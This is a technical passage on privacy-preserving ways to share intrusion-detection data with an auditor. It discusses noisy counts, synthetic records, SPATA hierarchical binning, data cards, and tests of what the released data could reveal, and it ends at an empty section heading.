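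Rare records are a harder problem. In *Auditing and Generating Synthetic Data with Controllable Trust Trade-offs*, Belgodere, Dognin and colleagues (2023) trained fraud detectors on synthetic card transactions and tested them on 100,000 transactions from the source data, which itself came from a rule-based simulation. A detector trained on the source data reached a macro F1 of 0.88, compared with 0.79 for one trained on synthetic data without differential privacy. With differential privacy at $\varepsilon=20$ or below, the score was between 0.48 and 0.50. When fraud is rare, a detector scores about 0.50 if it never reports any fraud, so at those settings the synthetic data had apparently lost nearly all the information that distinguishes fraud. The score recovered to 0.70 at $\varepsilon=50$, but that $\varepsilon$ is far too high to give a meaningful privacy guarantee.

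The deployed model can classify synthetic rows without any conversion, but the generator also produced their labels. If the deployed model disagrees with a label, the auditor cannot tell whether the model or the generator is wrong.

### Noisy totals

The owner can also keep all the records and release only counts with noise added:

$$\tilde c=c+\text{Laplace}(1/\varepsilon).$$

This is differentially private if one person's record can change the count by at most one. A typical release is a confusion matrix, a table of how many records in each class the model classified correctly and incorrectly. Zaccour and colleagues describe a 2021 investigation of the Dutch tax administration's fraud detection algorithm for childcare benefits, in which the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used only confusion matrices. Its analysis later served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings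 against the government.

In a robustness audit, the owner would run the attack, count the attack records that the detector still flags, and release that count with noise added. The noise has an average size of $1/\varepsilon$ records, however large the table is. With the 400 attack records in the operator's specification, $\varepsilon=0.5$ gives an average error of two records, or half a percentage point. At $\varepsilon=0.05$ the average error is 20 records, or five points, which is enough to turn a pass into a failure. Each additional figure released weakens the protection. If the operator publishes four scores on the same records and wants a total $\varepsilon$ of 0.5, each score can use an $\varepsilon$ of 0.125, which gives an average error of two points.

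Totals contain no distances or links between columns, and no data points to feed to the deployed model. The auditor can therefore use totals to see the result of an attack, but not to design one.

### Evidence from fairness audits

Zaccour and colleagues tested noisy totals and synthetic records in simulated fairness audits. These audits compared racial groups, so they bear on robustness only by analogy. The repeat-offending model predicted which of 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia would reoffend within three years. The healthcare model predicted which of 221,702 people in New York State had public insurance. The main measure was the gap between the groups' shares of positive predictions for the parole model, and the average of the gaps in true positive and false positive rates for the insurance model.

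They randomly split each dataset 100 times, using 70% to train the model and 30% to audit it. Auditing the full 30% gave a baseline 95% confidence interval for each measure. They then degraded the audit data and checked how many new estimates still fell inside that interval, and whether an auditor would have drawn the wrong conclusion. To include severe bias, they also made a version of each case in which they reassigned 95% of the people with positive predictions to the disadvantaged group.

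| What the auditor received | Result |
|---|---|
| Confusion matrices for each group, with noise | Unlikely to mislead above 5,000 records at $\varepsilon=0.05$; at 1,000 records, $\varepsilon$ had to be about 0.5 |
| Individual records and the model's predictions | Unlikely to mislead with complete data and a reasonable sample, but unreliable below 1,000 records and misleading with synthetic data |
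| Individual records without predictions, plus the model's type and settings, so that the auditor could train a copy | As reliable as having the predictions for the same number of audited records, but the parole audit would have needed about 160% more data |

"Unlikely to mislead" is a modest standard. With 1,000 records and $\varepsilon=0.5$, only 8% to 63% of the estimates fell inside the baseline interval. Much of that spread probably came from the small sample. On the parole data, where the figures were 41% and 63%, samples of about 1,550 individual records with no noise at all did little better overall, at 50% and 59%. (The published figures for 5,000 records need some caution, because two of the four rows are identical to those for 1,000 records.)

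Synthetic data did much worse. Zaccour and colleagues generated 100 synthetic tables with each of several generators. Averaged over both datasets and all measures, only 4% to 9% of the estimates fell inside the baseline interval, and in the high-disparity cases practically none did. Wherever the real data showed a disparity, the synthetic data understated it. Data from PrivBayes made the groups appear equally treated whether the true disparity was low or high. On one measure in the low-disparity parole case, 84% of its estimates fell inside the interval, but any method that always shows equality would do well when the groups really are nearly equal.

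The generators may have failed mainly because they did not reproduce the links between race, the other columns and the outcome closely enough. This seems more likely than privacy noise, because relaxing PrivBayes from $\varepsilon=1$ to $\varepsilon=5$ made almost no difference, and the generators without differential privacy failed too.

Withholding features was also risky. Both datasets had 18 features. When the auditor had to query the model without the least important ones, the insurance audit became unreliable once two or three were missing, and the parole audit once five to seven were missing. An operator that drops a sensitive column from its logs before a query test could cause the same kind of error.

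### Whether the fairness studies conflict

Yuan and Wang (2025) reach a more favourable conclusion in *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data*. In their scheme, the auditor receives the real table, generates a synthetic one to keep for future audits, and discards the original. An owner that cannot share the real table would have to run the generator itself.

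Their generator measures the distribution of every column and of selected pairs of columns, adding noise for a total $\varepsilon$ of 1. It selects the pairs by joining all the columns into a tree using the strongest links between them. They applied it to three public datasets on income (Adult), reoffending (COMPAS) and diabetes, drew 100 synthetic tables from each, and compared six measures of fairness between the sexes on the real and synthetic data. The average difference was below 0.1 for every model, and they concluded that synthetic data is a good approximation for auditing fairness.

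Whether 0.1 is small depends on the size of the disparities. The middle column below shows the average of the six real disparities that Yuan and Wang report for each model, and the last column shows the average error.

| Dataset and model | Average real disparity | Average error on synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, random forest | 0.0919 | 0.0775 |
| Adult, logistic regression | 0.0968 | 0.0829 |
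| Adult, nearest neighbours | 0.1106 | 0.0945 |
| COMPAS, random forest | 0.0870 | 0.0727 |
| Diabetes, random forest | 0.0108 | 0.0078 |

An auditor who ignored the data and always reported a disparity of zero would have the average error shown in the middle column. That error is below 0.1 for four of the five models, so an average error below 0.1 is weak evidence that the synthetic data is any good. The synthetic data did only slightly better than always reporting zero.

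The individual figures are more worrying, because 12 of the 30 disparities exceed 0.1 on the real data and all 12 fall below 0.1 on the synthetic data. For the random forest on the Adult data, the gap between men and women in positive predictions shrinks from 0.1933 to 0.0114, so an auditor using the synthetic table would have missed it.

The two studies therefore agree on what happens to large disparities but disagree on how much error is acceptable. One of the disparities in Zaccour and colleagues' parole audits was only 0.07. Even with 1,000 real records, over 10% of samples pointed to bias against the wrong group, and an error as large as the average on COMPAS could hide such a disparity completely. On this evidence, Zaccour and colleagues are right to advise against synthetic data for fairness audits, at least when the generator wasn't designed with the audit question in mind.

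Yuan and Wang report that synthetic data became more accurate when they made the generator keep the link between the sensitive attribute and the outcome. It may also help the operator to keep the joint distribution of opened count, refused count and label. This is easy with two features, but with hundreds the parties would have to guess which links matter to the detector.

### Evidence closer to robustness

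Synthetic test data can misstate a model's performance. In *Analysis of the Deployment of Models Trained on Private Tabular Synthetic Data*, Pereira, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on private synthetic tables and tested them on both synthetic and real records. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; guessing scores 0.5. With one neural generator, the synthetic test overstated a model's AUC on the COMPAS data by 0.48. With the PrivBayes generator, it understated the AUC on the Adult data by up to 0.19.

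Synthesis could also create a bias that the original table did not have. Pereira and colleagues changed some labels in the COMPAS data so that a model trained on it gave positive predictions to 49% of African Americans and 46% of white people. When the model was trained on a PrivBayes version of the same data at $\varepsilon=10$, the figures were 59% and 30%. In a replacement test, the auditor would have blamed the original data for a bias that the generator had introduced. The owner can catch some of these errors by scoring the replacement model on real records before anyone relies on it.

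Belgodere and colleagues tested robustness by training classifiers on synthetic tables about bank customers, job applicants and law school applicants, then attacking them on real test records. The attacks used only the classifiers' outputs and were greedy, making the most promising change at each step. The researchers summarized the results in a robustness index from 0 to 1, which combines scores under attack with the drop in score caused by the attack. On these tables, differentially private synthetic data tended to give a higher index than non-private synthetic data.

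The pattern was different on intensive-care records, where classifiers trained on the real data had an index of 0.67. Those trained on non-private synthetic data ranged from 0.39 to 0.69, and those trained on private synthetic data from 0.29 to 0.50. An auditor with only the synthetic data could not have known whether a model trained on it was more or less robust than one trained on the original. The index is also hard to interpret, because a classifier that scores poorly on clean data has less room to drop under attack, and that small drop may be counted as robustness.

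An auditor needs a different comparison, between the deployed model's scores under attacks that start from synthetic records and its scores under attacks that start from real ones. Neither Belgodere and colleagues nor the fairness studies made this comparison. An owner who offers synthetic records for a query test should make it first and disclose the result.

### Which release to choose

The operator can use different releases for different purposes. For the owner-run test, it can give the auditor synthetic records to develop the attack code, with the validity constraints built in, and later publish the scores with a little noise. The query test is harder because a budget of three connections limits how much the release can hide. Rotated logs would preserve the distances but conceal which changes an intruder could make. Narrow bins would show those changes but protect very little, so the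 operator would have to rely on controlling who sees the release. If the operator cannot accept that, it should skip the query test and begin with the owner-run test.

| Release | Small distances | Rare records | Links between columns | Can the deployed model classify its points? | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bins | Lost below the bin width | Kept, unless k-anonymity removes them | Roughly kept, but exact rules can break | Yes, using midpoints | Query test, if the bins are narrower than the budget |
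| Group averages | Lost within each group | Pulled towards their neighbours | Linear rules kept, other links blurred | Yes | Learning feature scales and linear rules |
| Noise on each value | Lost below the noise level | Kept but displaced | Weakened, and rules break | Yes, after rounding and repair | Rough statistics, if the owner discloses the noise level |
| Rotation | Kept exactly, as straight-line distances | Kept | Kept but unreadable | Yes, if the owner reverses the rotation | Query test in which the owner checks validity |
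| Random projection | Roughly kept if enough columns remain | Mostly kept | Mixed together | No | Replacement test |
| Synthetic records without differential privacy | Unreliable | Some lost, others possibly near-copies of real records | Only those the generator captured | Yes, but the labels may be wrong | Developing attack code, after a privacy test |
| Synthetic records with differential privacy | Unreliable | Mostly lost when protection is strong | Mainly those selected in advance | Yes, but the labels may be wrong | Developing attack code |
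| Noisy totals | Not released | Appear only in counts | Not released | No | Reporting the scores of an owner-run test |

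## Converting a table into hierarchical bins

SPATA, the method of Vitorino and colleagues, divides each column into bins using the column's average and spread, then divides the contents of each bin again in the same way. It turns every value into a string of digits that shows its position among the others, without units or original figures. The number of rounds of division determines how much the release reveals, so the operator and the auditor need to agree on it before the conversion.

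### The first level

For each feature, SPATA calculates the mean $\mu$ and the population standard deviation $\sigma$, which is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. The user picks a number of bins $b$, which has to be odd and at least three so that one bin, number $b'=(b+1)/2$, lies in the centre. The centre bin runs from half a standard deviation below the mean to half a standard deviation above it. The other bins follow on both sides, each one standard deviation wide. The column's minimum and maximum cut off the outermost bins, and bins 1 and $b$ also take in anything further out. As a formula,

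$$\mathrm{bin}(x)=\min\Big(b,\ \max\Big(1,\ b'+\Big\lfloor\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}+\frac12\Big\rfloor\Big)\Big).$$

If all the values are equal, $\sigma$ is zero and they all belong in the centre bin.

With $b=9$, bin 5 is the centre. A column with the eight values 10, 20, 20, 30, 30, 30, 40 and 90 has a mean of 33.75 and a standard deviation of 22.88.

| Bin | Range | Values |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 to 22.31 | 10, 20, 20 |
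| 5 | 22.31 to 45.19 | 30, 30, 30, 40 |
| 6 | 45.19 to 68.07 | none |
| 7 | 68.07 to 90 | 90 |

At full width, bin 4 would reach down to −0.57 and bin 7 up to 90.95, but both stop at the ends of the data. Bins 1, 2, 3, 8 and 9 do not occur.

A value's bin depends only on its distance from the mean in standard deviations, so a column in bytes gets the same bins as the same column in kilobytes. Vitorino and colleagues present this as an advantage, because the same bin number marks an equivalent position in any feature. However, an auditor cannot recover the scale needed to set a perturbation budget from the bins alone.

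A single extreme value can push most of the other values into the same first-level bin. If the 90 were 900, the mean would rise to 135 and the standard deviation to 289. All the values from 10 to 40 would then share bin 5. Network traffic often has such extremes, since most connections are small and a few are very large.

### Bins within bins

SPATA recovers the lost detail by treating the contents of each bin as a new column with its own mean and standard deviation. In the column with the 900, a second round puts 10, 20, 30 and 40 into bins 3, 4, 5 and 7 of the old bin 5. The digits from successive rounds, written one after another, form the **code** for a value. With $V$ for the list of values under division and $V_s$ for those in its bin $s$, the rule is

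$$\mathrm{code}(x,V)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } x \text{ is outside the range of } V\\ \mathrm{bin}(x,V) & \text{if one bin covers the whole range of } V\\ \mathrm{bin}(x,V)\,\Vert\,\mathrm{code}(x,V_s),\ s=\mathrm{bin}(x,V) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\Vert$ means joining the digits. Nine is the largest number of bins that keeps one digit per level. With 11 bins, the string 111 could mean bin 1 then bin 11, bin 11 then bin 1, or bin 1 three times.

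In the original eight-value column, bin 4 contains 10, 20 and 20, with a mean of 16.67 and a standard deviation of 4.71. Its centre bin runs from 14.31 to 19.02, so 10 falls in bin 4 and 20 in bin 6. Bin 5 contains 30, 30, 30 and 40, with a mean of 32.5 and a standard deviation of 4.33, which puts 30 in bin 4 and 40 in bin 7. Each group now holds only one distinct value, so the next round adds a 5 and stops.

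| Value | First level | Second level | Third level | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 445 |
| 20 (twice) | 4 | 6 | 5 | 465 |
| 30 (three times) | 5 | 4 | 5 | 545 |
| 40 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 575 |
| 90 | 7 | 5 | | 75 |

The final 5 carries no information, and Vitorino and colleagues use it inconsistently. Their formula adds it, but their illustration leaves it out. In the illustration, a value passes through bins 4, 6 and 3 into a group that cannot be divided further, and its code is 463, where the formula would give 4635. Anyone comparing codes from two programs should check which convention each follows.

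Values on bin edges need the same check. No value in the example lies on an edge between two bins, but adding another 30 would put the 30s on one. The group in bin 5 would then be 30, 30, 30, 30 and 40, with a mean of 32 and a standard deviation of exactly 4, so its centre bin would start at 30. The formula above assigns a value on an edge to the higher bin, so the code for 30 would become 555. If edge values went to the lower bin instead, the code would stay at 545.

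By the second level, every distinct value in the example has its own code (44, 46, 54, 57 and 75), so the conversion has only relabelled the data. The auditor can still see that the column has five distinct values, how often each occurs and, once all the codes have the same length, their order.

If nothing limits the recursion, every distinct value in a column ends up in its own bin. In a list with at least two distinct values, the smallest and largest are always at least two standard deviations apart. They cannot share a bin that is one standard deviation wide, and they cannot share bin 1 or bin $b$, because each of those lies entirely on one side of the mean. Every round therefore separates some values until each is alone, so binning protects a single value only if the recursion stops earlier. Vitorino and colleagues call the number of levels the granularity and used eight for CICIDS, one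 of their two intrusion-detection datasets. Eight levels of nine bins allow about 43 million codes per feature, far more than are needed to give each of the million-odd rows its own code.

### From codes to combinations

SPATA converts each feature separately, then joins a record's codes into a tuple called its **combination**. The combination keeps the record's class label. The method is deterministic, so the operator can rerun it on the original table and get the same release.

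The table below applies nine bins to the six records of the toy detector.

| Record | True label | Opened, refused | Combination at one level | Combination at two levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | benign | 12, 1 | (4, 4) | (44, 44) |
| B | benign | 24, 3 | (5, 4) | (55, 46) |
| C | attack | 28, 9 | (5, 5) | (56, 54) |
| D | attack | 60, 50 | (7, 7) | (75, 75) |
| E | attack | 20, 15 | (4, 5) | (46, 55) |
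| F | attack | 22, 22 | (5, 5) | (54, 56) |

At one level, records C and F have the same combination, so the release does not distinguish them. The auditor also cannot see C's evasion, because the code stays at 5 when the intruder cuts the opened count from 28 to 25. At two levels, the code changes from 56 to 55, so the auditor can see it. But every record then has a unique combination, and every value in both columns has its own code.

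Deeper recursion therefore gives the auditor more detail but exposes more of the owner's data. This conflict looks worse with six records than it would in a month of logs, where many machines behave alike and thousands of rows could share a two-level combination. Extra columns make the conflict worse, because two records share a combination only if they agree in every column.

### Counting what the classes share

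Vitorino and colleagues summarise the converted table with four counts. Let $P$ be the converted table, $y_i$ the label of row $i$, $p$ a code in column $j$, and $u$ a whole combination. For a class $k$, the first two counts measure how often a code or a combination occurs:

$$n_{\text{code}}=\#\{i: y_i=k,\ P_{ij}=p\},\qquad n_{\text{combo}}=\#\{i: y_i=k,\ P_{i*}=u\}.$$

The other two count the classes in which the code or the combination occurs at all:

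$$o_{\text{code}}=\#\{k: p \text{ occurs in column } j \text{ of class } k\},\qquad o_{\text{combo}}=\#\{k: u \text{ occurs in class } k\}.$$

In the toy table at one level, code 5 for opened connections occurs once among benign records and twice among attacks, so its overlap count is two. Code 4 also occurs in both classes. Every code for refused connections occurs in only one class, and so does every combination.

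These counts limit what a replacement model can learn. If records from two classes share a combination of codes, a classifier that reads only the codes must give them the same answer and will get some of them wrong. With the opened codes alone, no classifier could get more than four of the six toy records right. Deeper recursion usually removes such overlaps, which is why Vitorino and colleagues recommend more levels for complex datasets.

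The counts describe the labels in the table, not the deployed model. The deployed detector gives more weight to opened connections and misses record E, although the counts could suggest that it relies on refusals, because at one level the refused codes separate attacks from benign traffic perfectly. The auditor still has to query the detector to find its decision boundary.

### Distances between codes

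Subtracting one code from another gives a poor measure of the distance between the original values. In the eight-value column, 10, 20, 30 and 40 are equally spaced, but their codes, 445, 465, 545 and 575, differ by 20, 80 and 30. The largest jump is between 20 and 30 because they fall on opposite sides of a first-level edge, and a change in the first digit outweighs any change in the later ones.

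The toy detector shows how this affects a perturbation budget. At two levels, opened counts of 20 and 22 have codes 46 and 54, while counts of 24 and 28 have codes 55 and 56. A limit of one code unit would allow a change from 24 to 28, which exceeds the budget of three connections, but forbid a change from 20 to 22, which is within it. This is another reason to keep the budget in original units. The owner has to check the budget after converting the auditor's points back to those units.

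Codes of different lengths can reverse the order of values. As a whole number, 75 is smaller than 445, so the largest value in the eight-value column would appear smallest. Padding short codes with centre digits, which turns 75 into 755, fixes this without adding information. Decision trees then lose little from the coding, since they only check which values lie above a threshold. But a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, so uneven gaps between codes affect it as if they were real differences.

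Many whole numbers between two codes are not codes. Of the 79 numbers between 465 and 545, 17 contain a zero, which never stands for a bin, and the other 62 do not occur in the column. With eight levels, fewer than half of the whole numbers from 11111111 to 99999999 are free of zeros, and a real column uses only a small fraction of those. An attack program that adds a small amount to a code will therefore usually produce a meaningless number. It needs a list of the codes that occur and should move from one to the next.

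The conversion also hides relationships between columns. Record E has 15 refused connections out of 20 opened, but its refused code, 55, is higher than its opened code, 46. Record F has equal counts but different codes. The auditor cannot check from the codes that refusals never exceed connections, so either the owner has to enforce that rule during conversion or the auditor has to learn enough about the bins to enforce it.

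### Categories and new values

Means and standard deviations make no sense for a feature such as the network protocol. In their experiments, Vitorino and colleagues first merged rare categories, then used one-hot encoding, which replaces each categorical feature with a column of zeros and ones for each category. After this, CICIDS had 65 numerical and 12 categorical columns, and IoT23, a dataset of attacks on internet-connected devices, had 4 numerical and 20 categorical columns.

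If the owner bins such a column like any other, its codes depend on how common the category is. For a protocol that half the records use, zero becomes 45 and one becomes 65. If 1% of the records use it, they become 55 and 95. The auditor can estimate a category's frequency from its codes alone. Changing a record's protocol also means changing two columns together, because each record has exactly one protocol.

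SPATA gives the code 0 to any later value outside the column's original range, so that the analysis disregards it. In the eight-value column, 5 and 95 both become 0, although 5 is below every recorded value and 95 is above. This is a problem for an intrusion detector, because traffic more extreme than anything in the logs is often important.

Even a value inside the range can have a code that ends in a zero. Under the formula, 25 falls in bin 5 at the first level, but the recorded values in that bin run only from 30 to 40, so 25 gets the code 50. With unlimited recursion, every value that was not in the original column gets a code ending in a zero, including most of the changed values that an attack would produce. Limiting the depth avoids much of the problem, because a wider bin can include values that the logs do not contain.

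### Converting codes back

To turn the auditor's combinations back into records for the query test, the operator needs the lower and upper edges of every code in every column, the column names and order, the list of merged categories, and a rule for choosing one value from each range.

Whether a test counts can depend on the last item. Suppose the auditor asks for record C with its opened code changed from 56 to 55. In the toy table, code 55 covers the range from 23.42 to 25.91, which contains the whole numbers 24 and 25. If the operator picks 25, record C has moved by three connections and the detector labels it benign, so the auditor has found a failure within the budget. If the operator picks 24, the detector makes the same mistake, but the record has moved by four connections, so the result does not count. The parties could agree that the operator picks the value closest to the starting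 record.

Anyone who has the bin edges can undo the conversion, so the operator should keep them out of the release. The current software makes it easy to release them by mistake. Version 0.5.0 of Vitorino and colleagues' package saves the results in a single file, the SPATA Card, which has fields for the minimum and maximum of every code's bin alongside the codes and counts. An operator that sends the complete file therefore sends the edges too. If a bin contains only one distinct value, its minimum and maximum may both be that value.

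### Running time and software

Conversion is unlikely to be too slow. On a machine with a six-core processor and 16 gigabytes of memory, Vitorino and colleagues took 229.61 seconds to convert CICIDS at eight levels. IoT23 took 9.92 seconds, mainly because most of its columns are categorical and have few distinct values. An operator could convert its logs at several depths and compare the results before choosing one, as long as it discloses the trial versions to the auditor.

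The software is less mature than the method. Vitorino and colleagues published version 0.0.0 under the open MIT licence on 1 June 2025, with a repository of about five kilobytes and a note that the project was under development. Version 0.2.0 contained code but no description of how it worked. The description of version 0.5.0 explains the file format and the main functions, but the official SPATA documentation page still contains only a notice that documentation will be available soon. Springer published the paper in 2026, and the developers ask users in the package description to cite that version.

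Version 0.5.0 also goes beyond the paper. It distinguishes continuous, discrete and categorical features, generates new records for chosen combinations, and calculates separate truth, indeterminacy and falsity values for each code and class. It can also produce a model card, which the paper left to future work. For the card, the owner supplies the model's prediction function, and the software examines "all the possible regions" of the model's decision boundaries. The paper calls these regions combinations.

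If that means every possible combination of codes, it will work only for small tables. At one level, the toy table has three codes in each column, which makes nine possible combinations, five of them in use. With 65 numerical columns, as in CICIDS, three codes per column would give about $10^{31}$ combinations, so an auditor would have to choose which combinations to test.

### Data cards

Vitorino and colleagues designed SPATA partly to improve data cards, the documents that tell people what a dataset contains and how to use it responsibly. Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson (2022) developed the format in *Data Cards* with 12 teams at a large technology company, who produced 22 cards for images, text, tables and other data. Their standard template covers 31 aspects of a dataset, including measurable attributes, but the emphasis is on context that nobody can work out from the data alone,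 such as where the records came from, how people labelled them and what the dataset is for.

According to Vitorino and colleagues, existing cards usually list the features and classes but often omit the distribution of values within each class. SPATA's codes and counts provide this information. A card for the operator's logs could show which ranges of traffic occur in each class, how often, and where attacks resemble normal use, none of which would appear in a list of column names and averages.

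The operator still has to write the rest of the card, because the codes do not show who decided that a record was an attack, which features an intruder can change, or that refusals cannot exceed connections. Google Research's *standardize and automate*, a guide to writing data cards, recommends automating answers based on calculation but warns against automating those that need human accountability, such as labelling policies. A named engineer should therefore be accountable for the attack labels in the operator's logs, because a wrong label would make every score in the audit less reliable.

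The card should also list anything the operator has left out. Participants in the research by Pushkarna and colleagues wanted to know whether missing information was proprietary or unknown. An auditor who knows that the operator withheld a column can ask for the owner-run test to include its effect. Otherwise, the auditor will treat the remaining columns as complete.

Pushkarna and colleagues also warn that too much transparency can leave a system open to attackers. For an intrusion detector, the class-overlap counts may be the most sensitive part of the card, because a combination that occurs in both benign and attack records describes an attack that looks like ordinary traffic.

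## Testing what the transformed data reveal

The operator needs to know what an outsider could learn from a converted table before sending it to the auditor. Vitorino and colleagues write that SPATA projects records "without risking data leakage", because a combination contains no values from the original table. However, they report no attempt to recover the data and give no formal guarantee. The claim is true in the narrow sense that nobody can read 28 connections off the code 56. But every record still has its own row and the codes keep the order of the values, so an outsider has a lot of information to use in inferring the original data.

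The operator should run four tests, in this order. The tests for uniqueness and precision mostly need counting, so they come before the simulated attacks.

| Question | Measure | Stop the release if |
|---|---|---|
| Is anyone's record unique? | Number of different people who share each combination, using the columns an outsider could know | Any combination belongs to fewer than ten people |
| How narrowly can an outsider locate a value? | Width of the range in which the best attack places it | The range is narrower than the limit the owner set for that column in advance |
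| Can an outsider tell that someone is in the data? | Share of people in the data whom the best attack identifies while wrongly flagging 1% of people outside it | The share is above 2.7% for the most exposed records |
| Can an outsider infer a hidden attribute? | Success rate for people in the release, minus the rate for similar people left out of it | The difference is clearly above five percentage points |

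No standard sets these limits. The ten people and the five points are illustrative, and the 2.7% corresponds to differential privacy at $\varepsilon=1$. If a release fails, the operator can use fewer levels, drop columns or go straight to the owner-run test. It could still show the table to an auditor on its premises, but then only the contract and supervision would protect the data.

### Counting unique records

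The simplest measure is the share of rows whose combination occurs only once:

$$U=\frac{1}{n}\,\#\{i:\text{the combination of row } i \text{ occurs once in the table}\}.$$

In the toy table, $U$ is four out of six at one level and six out of six at two levels. The owner can calculate $U$ from SPATA's combination counts, summed across classes.

Vitorino and colleagues do not report this share for either of their datasets, but a rough calculation suggests that it would be high. A table with a million rows and 13 unrelated columns, each with three equally common codes, has about 1.6 million possible combinations, and about 53% of its rows would be unique. CICIDS has 65 numerical columns, and Vitorino and colleagues converted it at eight levels instead of one. Real columns overlap and many machines behave alike, which lowers the share, but a release that detailed would almost certainly fail.

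The owner should count how many people share each combination of values. A machine that sends the same signal every minute produces 1,440 identical rows a day, so counting rows would make its combination look common even though it belongs to one customer.

An outsider also rarely knows every column. A customer of the operator may know how many connections its own machines opened but not how the operator labelled them. If the known columns single out a row, the customer can find it and read its other columns. The owner should therefore repeat the count for each set of columns that an outsider could plausibly know.

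### How narrowly a code locates a value

The range of values behind a code limits how much the code reveals. For an idealised column, the width of that range is a matter of arithmetic. If the values spread evenly over a range of width $R$, their standard deviation is $R/\sqrt{12}$, or about $0.29R$. An interior SPATA bin is one standard deviation wide, and the values inside it are again evenly spread, so every level divides the width by $\sqrt{12}$. After eight levels it is

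$$\frac{R}{(\sqrt{12})^{8}}=\frac{R}{12^{4}}=\frac{R}{20{,}736}.$$

On a scale from 0 to 200,000, that is about 10 units. The bins at the ends of the range are even narrower.

| Levels | Width of an interior bin | Rows in that bin, out of a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57,735 | 288,675 |
| 2 | 16,667 | 83,333 |
| 4 | 1,389 | 6,944 |
| 8 | 9.6 | 48 |

These figures were calculated rather than measured on a real release. In the skewed columns of network data, an ordinary value may have a wider range than the table suggests, and an extreme value may be the only one in its bin.

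The 10 units matter only if an outsider can work out the range behind a code and connect the row to someone. To find the range, the outsider needs the number of bins and the column's approximate distribution, including its smallest and largest values. Protocol limits and public datasets can supply much of this. Because SPATA is open source and deterministic, the outsider can also run it on similar traffic to estimate the bin edges. To connect the row to someone, the outsider needs to know some of the other values for that person's machine. Without any of this, the outsider learns only that some machine's count was, for example, slightly above average.

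A customer can sometimes narrow down someone else's value without knowing the bin edges. Suppose it owns the machines behind records E and B, which opened 20 and 24 connections, and can pick out their rows. Their codes at two levels are 46 and 55. Record F belongs to someone else and has the code 54, which lies between those two, so F's machine must have opened 21, 22 or 23 connections.

Cryptographers know this weakness from order-preserving encryption, which lets a database sort values without decrypting them. If every possible value occurs in a column, sorting the encrypted values reveals them all. A month of traffic includes all 24 hours, so if each hour has its own code, the sorted codes correspond to hours 0 to 23. When some values are missing, the attacker can compare ranks with a public dataset. A code higher than 90% of the others probably stands for a value near the 90th percentile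 of similar traffic.

Methods that preserve distances also fail against an attacker who knows a few of the original records. With $d$ columns, the distances to $d+1$ known records are usually enough to fix the position of any other record. An attacker who knows no original records but has similar data from elsewhere can often estimate a rotation. The directions in which the data vary most rotate with the table, so the attacker can line them up with the same directions in the other dataset. If the data vary by clearly different amounts along these directions, only the sign of each direction remains unknown, which leaves four possibilities for two columns. A random projection gives the attacker rougher estimates.

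The owner should run these attacks with the best public data it can find and record the narrowest range they produce in each column. It can set the limit by deciding how precise a figure it would publish next to a customer's name. For the toy detector, a limit of three or more connections rules out the query test.

### Whether someone is in the data

A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a particular record was in the original table. *Ensembling Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Generative Models* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an insurer that obtains a hospital's synthetic cancer data. If the insurer can tell that an applicant was in the original data, it learns the applicant's diagnosis. Membership in the operator's logs reveals whose machines were on the network.

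To test for this, the owner makes many releases, half with a chosen record in the table and half without it, and an attack program guesses which is which. Let $\bar\alpha$ be the upper confidence limit on how often the program wrongly says "in", and $\bar\beta$ the limit on how often it wrongly says "out". Annamalai, Ganev and De Cristofaro (2024), in *What do you want from theory alone?*, convert these error rates into a lower bound on the privacy parameter. In its simplest form, it is

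$$\varepsilon_{\text{emp}}=\max\left\{\ln\frac{1-\bar\alpha}{\bar\beta},\ \ln\frac{1-\bar\beta}{\bar\alpha},\ 0\right\}.$$

If both limits are 10%, the lower bound on $\varepsilon$ is $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. A guarantee of $\varepsilon=1$ therefore does not hold, and the owner must stop the release whatever the other tests show. The 2.7% limit follows from the same reasoning. At $\varepsilon=1$, an attack that wrongly flags 1% of outsiders can correctly identify at most $e\times 1\%$ of the people in the data.

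The chosen record should be one of the most exposed, because an average can hide a serious leak about a few people. Annamalai and colleagues picked 100 likely candidates, ran 64 short trials on each and chose the easiest to detect. In intrusion logs, such a record would often be a rare attack.

They then tested six programs described as producing differentially private synthetic tables. Four of them leaked more than their stated privacy guarantees allowed, because they read the list of categories or the smallest and largest values directly from the original table. In the toy table, record D has a count of 60 opened connections and no other record has more than 28, so publishing the maximum of 60 reveals that D is in the data.

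A failed attack does not prove that a release is safe. Annamalai and colleagues attacked a program called MST at $\varepsilon=4$. An attacker who saw only the synthetic data could not show any leakage, so the estimate of $\varepsilon$ was 0.00. When the attacker could also inspect the fitted model, the estimate rose to 3.10.

No single attack works best on every synthetic table. Ward and colleagues tried eight attacks on 2,565 synthetic tables, which they made with nine generators from 57 datasets. The attacker had only the synthetic table and a sample of similar real records. The most successful attack had the highest AUC on only 16.2% of the tables. A randomly chosen combination of attacks beat a randomly chosen single attack on 90.6% of the tables, and the gains from adding attacks levelled off after about ten. An owner should therefore run several attacks and judge the release by the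 strongest result, whether from one attack or a combination.

These experiments concern synthetic records, which SPATA does not generate. SPATA is deterministic, and adding a record adds a row to its output, so a particular output has probability one with the record and zero without it. No finite $\varepsilon$ allows that, so SPATA does not satisfy differential privacy at any setting. One record can also change other people's codes. Without record D, the one-level codes for opened connections would differ in four of the five remaining records.

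The owner still has to measure how easily a realistic outsider could succeed, because the lack of a guarantee does not show this. Repeated conversion could be slow. Annamalai and colleagues trained 10,000 generators for each experiment, and converting CICIDS 10,000 times at eight levels would take about 27 days on the machine that Vitorino and colleagues used.

*Phantoms and Disclosures* (Amin, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes a less demanding method that needs only one release. The owner leaves some records out as a control group when producing the release, then compares how often details from the included and excluded records appear in it. The control group is needed because some matches would occur even if a record had not been used. In synthetic text based on a finance dataset, such matches accounted for 271 of the 763 that involved personal details.

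Their experiments were on text, but the idea also applies to tables. The operator could build the release from half its customers' records, convert the other half using the same bin edges, and check how often each half's complete combinations of codes occur in the release. The released half always matches. At eight levels, the other half would rarely match except where machines behave identically, so an outsider who knew a machine's full record and the bin edges could usually tell whether it was in the release.

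### Whether an outsider can infer a hidden attribute
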